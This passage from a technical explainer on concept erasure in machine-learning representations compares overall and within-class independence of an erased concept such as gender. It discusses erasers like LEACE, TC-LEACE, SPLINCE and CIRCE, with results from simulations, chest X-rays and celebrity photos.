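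s = αu₁ + √(1 − α²) · ε,

where ε is independent noise from N(0, 1). The concept C had four equally common values, one for each quarter of the scores. At α = 0 it was independent of all three quantities, and at α = 1 it was fully determined by u₁. A fixed random network turned the three quantities and the concept into a vector X of 16 numbers.

They trained a new autoencoder for each of nine values of α, using 6,000 examples, and tested it on 2,000 others. The concept stayed erased at every α, and only u₁ became harder to recover from Z. Even so, Z kept most of the information about u₁ up to α = 0.5.

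At α = 1, most of this loss is unavoidable. The concept then determines which quarter of its distribution u₁ lies in, so Z can keep at most u₁'s position within that quarter. That position explains only about 11% of the variance in u₁.

The decoder also became less accurate at changing the concept. Its mean squared error against the true vector for the new concept value rose from 0.011 at α = 0 to 0.206 at α = 1. Leaving the vector unchanged would have given an error of about 1.5.

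The simulation is an easier case than real text because the correlated content is a single quantity, independent of the others. In a biography, the words that suggest nursing also carry other information about the person. The result shows that the autoencoder can lose only the correlated content when that content is separable. It does not show that the content is separable in BERT vectors.

### Independence within each task class

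The eraser can avoid some of this loss by making Z independent of gender among people with the same profession, rather than independent of gender overall. A code that reveals only the profession meets this condition, even if most nurses are women.

Neither condition implies the other. Suppose the data contain 100 women and 100 men, each a nurse or a surgeon, and the erased representation is a single bit. The table shows how many people get the value 1 under two possible codes.

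| Group | People | Balanced code | Profession code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Male nurses | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Female surgeons | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Male surgeons | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| All women | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| All men | 100 | 50 | 20 |

The balanced code is independent of gender overall because half of the women and half of the men get a 1. Among nurses, however, it is 1 for every man but only 62.5% of the women, so someone who knows a person's profession can still learn about their gender from the code. A classifier that predicts "nurse" for 1 and "surgeon" for 0 is right for 140 of the 200 people, or 70%, which is the most the base-rate bound allows.

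The profession code identifies every profession correctly and gives no information about gender beyond what the profession itself gives. But the code is 1 for 80% of the women and 20% of the men, so anyone who sees only the code can guess gender with 80% accuracy.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that no useful code can meet both conditions when two task classes are correlated with the concept. Let h₁ and h₀ be the probabilities that the code is 1 for nurses and surgeons. If the code meets the conditional requirement, these probabilities are the same for women and men. The share of each gender with a 1 is then

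h₀ + (share of nurses) · (h₁ − h₀).

The share of nurses differs between women and men, so the code can be 1 equally often in both groups only if h₁ = h₀. The code then carries no information about the profession. The same proof works for any representation Z if "the code is 1" is replaced by "Z lies in a given region".

This result applies to methods such as Obliviator, LEOPARD, MUtE and the autoencoder. If any of them made Z fully independent of a concept correlated with a two-class task, but kept information about the task, Z would contain information about the concept within at least one task class. A stronger penalty or a better encoder could not prevent this.

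With more than two task classes, the two conditions conflict less. A code could meet both if it distinguished only between groups of professions with the same share of women. For example, it could merge nurses with surgeons in suitable proportions and still separate them from another group with the same share of women. It would have to lose the distinctions most closely tied to gender.

### Choosing the condition

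The right condition depends on the purpose of the erasure. If an employer must select women and men at equal rates, Z has to be independent of gender overall. If the employer may use a person's profession but nothing else that reveals gender, the conditional version fits better.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues considered a different purpose in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021). They wanted predictions that would stay the same if the concept changed while everything else that shaped the text stayed fixed. Such a predictor can use only the part of the text that the concept doesn't affect. They showed that the statistical condition it has to meet depends on how the text and the label arise:

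- If the label comes before the text, as a profession comes before a biography, this part of the text depends on the concept only through the label. The predictions must then be independent of the concept within each task class.
- If the text comes first and determines the label, as when readers rate a finished review, this part can be independent of the concept overall but dependent on it within a class. When a common cause links concept and label, the predictions must be independent of the concept overall.

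Veitch and colleagues therefore penalised MMD either between whole groups (the overall penalty) or between members of the groups with the same task label (the conditional penalty). By this reasoning, Bias in Bios needs the conditional penalty, and so does DIAL-Sentiment if the writer's mood shapes the tweet, but the erasers tested on these benchmarks use the overall penalty. Even with the right penalty, matching the distributions is necessary but not sufficient for the invariance that Veitch and colleagues wanted, so a predictor's output can still depend on the concept.

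Computing MMD separately for each task class is harder if the task label is continuous, such as a rating or an age, because few examples share exactly the same value. CIRCE, which Pogodin and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2023), avoids this problem. It measures

‖E[φ(Z) ⊗ (ψ(C, Y) − E[ψ(C, Y) | Y])]‖²,

where φ and ψ are kernel features. The subtraction removes whatever the task label alone predicts about the concept. With sufficiently rich kernels, the result is zero exactly when Z and C are independent given Y. The conditional average involves only the labels, so a regression can estimate it once before training. The encoder can then change at every step without requiring a new regression.

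For one-hot labels, the measure is

Σ_y p_y² · HSIC(Z, C | Y = y),

where p_y is the share of texts in task class y. It is thus a weighted sum of the HSIC values within the classes. Because the shares are squared, rare professions count for very little, so an eraser trained on this penalty could leave a great deal of gender information in their vectors.

### A test on chest X-rays

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* compares the two conditions with linear erasers on images. Its main example is a hospital that shares vectors of chest X-rays so that others can train models to detect a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. The data are 19,237 X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. About 88% of those with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others.

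Full independence would force the error rates for X-rays with and without a tube to sum to at least 0.77. Since only 7% of the X-rays show a tube, a model could still be 94% accurate overall while misdiagnosing 77% of the X-rays with a tube.

The diagnosis alone also predicts tube status well, with an AUROC of 0.886, where 0.5 is guessing. The paper treats this inference as permitted and counts as leakage only what the vectors add beyond the diagnosis.

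LEACE doesn't make this distinction. Let s be the share of X-rays with a collapsed lung, k_y the covariance between X and the concept within diagnosis y, μ_y the mean vector for that diagnosis and ρ_y the share of its X-rays with a tube. Then

Cov(X, C) = (1 − s)k₀ + sk₁ + s(1 − s)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The last term points along the difference between the two diagnoses. LEACE removes the direction of the whole sum, so it can damage the diagnosis without removing k₀ and k₁ separately. A variant called TC-LEACE removes the directions of k₀ and k₁ and allows the last term to remain. It deletes at most two dimensions and can be applied to a new image without knowing its diagnosis.

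The study used separate groups of patients to fit the erasers, train the attackers and run the tests. The table gives AUROC values for vectors from an encoder trained on chest X-rays.

| Prediction | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
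| Diagnosis, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

From the first row alone, TC-LEACE would appear to leak more than LEACE, and the LEACE vectors would appear to reveal less than the diagnosis alone (0.804 versus 0.886). The second row shows that both erasers still leak a lot, and about equally, to an attacker who knows the diagnosis. TC-LEACE avoids roughly three-quarters of the linear classifier's loss without increasing this leakage.

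About 73% of the loss under LEACE comes from comparisons between patients who differ in both diagnosis and tube status. After LEACE, a collapsed lung is harder for the linear classifier to detect in patients with a tube than in those without one. This happens because LEACE gives the two groups the same mean representation. If a linear score separates the diagnoses by d in both groups, LEACE has to lower the scores of patients with a tube by 0.77d relative to the others. The neural network loses little because equal means don't restrict it, but they don't restrict neural attackers either.

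SPLINCE, a linear eraser by Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, makes the covariance between Z and the concept zero while keeping the covariance with the task label unchanged. This is possible unless X covaries with both labels in the same direction. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, SPLINCE doesn't resolve the conflict, because keeping a linear task signal when the concept and task are correlated leaves some covariance with the concept within at least one task class. For a two-valued concept, SPLINCE also deletes the same information as LEACE, and retrained linear models without regularisation make the same predictions from both. On the X-rays, the two methods' results for retrained linear models differed by at most 0.009.

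Subtracting each group's mean made tube status easier to predict among patients with the same diagnosis, raising a neural attacker's AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944. This method regresses the vectors on tube status and removes the fitted part, so it needs the tube label of every image. Some of the difference between the group means is due to the diagnosis, so the subtraction shifts patients with the same diagnosis by different amounts depending on whether they have a tube.

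TC-LEACE's advantage depends on a strong correlation between concept and task. It was also tested on celebrity photographs with four encoders, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. The attributes in most pairs were only weakly correlated. In the most strongly correlated third of attribute pairs, TC-LEACE avoided about two-thirds of the linear loss that came from pairs of people who differed in both attributes. Over all 85 attribute pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original leakage within task classes.

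These experiments use only linear erasers, so they don't measure how much utility a nonlinear eraser would preserve by aiming for conditional independence. The autoencoder of Simai and colleagues could be a starting point. Replacing its penalty with HSIC computed within each task class would allow Z to keep the link between profession and gender, but training would require profession labels as well as gender labels.
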